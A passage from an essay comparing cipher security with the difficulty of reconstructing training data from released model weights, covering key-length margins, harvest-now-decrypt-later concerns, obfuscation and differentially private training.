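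A 3.5-fold saving is equivalent to shortening the key by less than two bits. It matters for a system that is already close to breakable, but it would reduce the search for the hospital's key only from 10^19 years to 3 × 10^18. The RSA attacks don't apply to the hospital's cipher anyway. They would matter if the hospital had kept a way to read the file by encrypting the 128-bit key under an RSA key and attaching the result, as is common when sending encrypted files, because breaking the RSA key would then be enough to read the file.

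In December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies said that these pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. But *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Changing to a stronger cipher protects future messages but not copies that someone has already made. Likewise, no later defence can protect published weights that an attacker has already downloaded.

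Those who favour time-bounded guarantees can reply that data also become less sensitive over time. An owner can choose t to cover the years in which a disclosure would still do harm, with a wide margin for better attacks. This works well for a cipher, where adding a few dozen bits to the key widens the margin enormously with little extra computation. Choosing t is harder for genetic data, which may remain sensitive for a person's relatives after that person has died.

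### Why a trained model is not a cipher

The main difficulty with ordinary models is that nobody has shown their training data is hard to recover. The hospital's cipher hasn't been proved secure either, but a standard cipher gets far more scrutiny than an assumption about one company's model would. InstaHide relied on such an assumption, and other researchers found a way around it within months.

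There are also reasons to expect training to be easier to reverse than encryption. Designers build a cipher so that a key with one wrong bit produces apparent noise, which gives an attacker no hint of being close. The attack by Haim and colleagues on image classifiers worked because the attacker could improve the guesses step by step. Training data also follow patterns that an attacker may know, unlike a secret key, which is random. And a model has to be useful to the people who download it, so it can't look like noise to them the way a ciphertext can to anyone without the key.

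In principle, an owner could scramble a model's program with a strong enough obfuscator, so that the weights would reveal no more than the outputs do. Ghazi and colleagues use this idea for their recognition task, but caution that obfuscation this strong may not be possible in general. Obfuscation also would not prevent leaks through the outputs, including the passages that language models repeat from their training text.

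An owner can already get a provable time-bounded guarantee by training with differentially private noise from a cryptographically secure generator. The only computational assumption is then about the generator, and the noise protects the records even if recovering them from an ordinary model turns out to be easy. However, the noise makes the model less accurate. To avoid that loss, someone would have to prove that reconstruction from a particular kind of model is as hard as breaking a trusted cipher, and ordinary training has no such proof.
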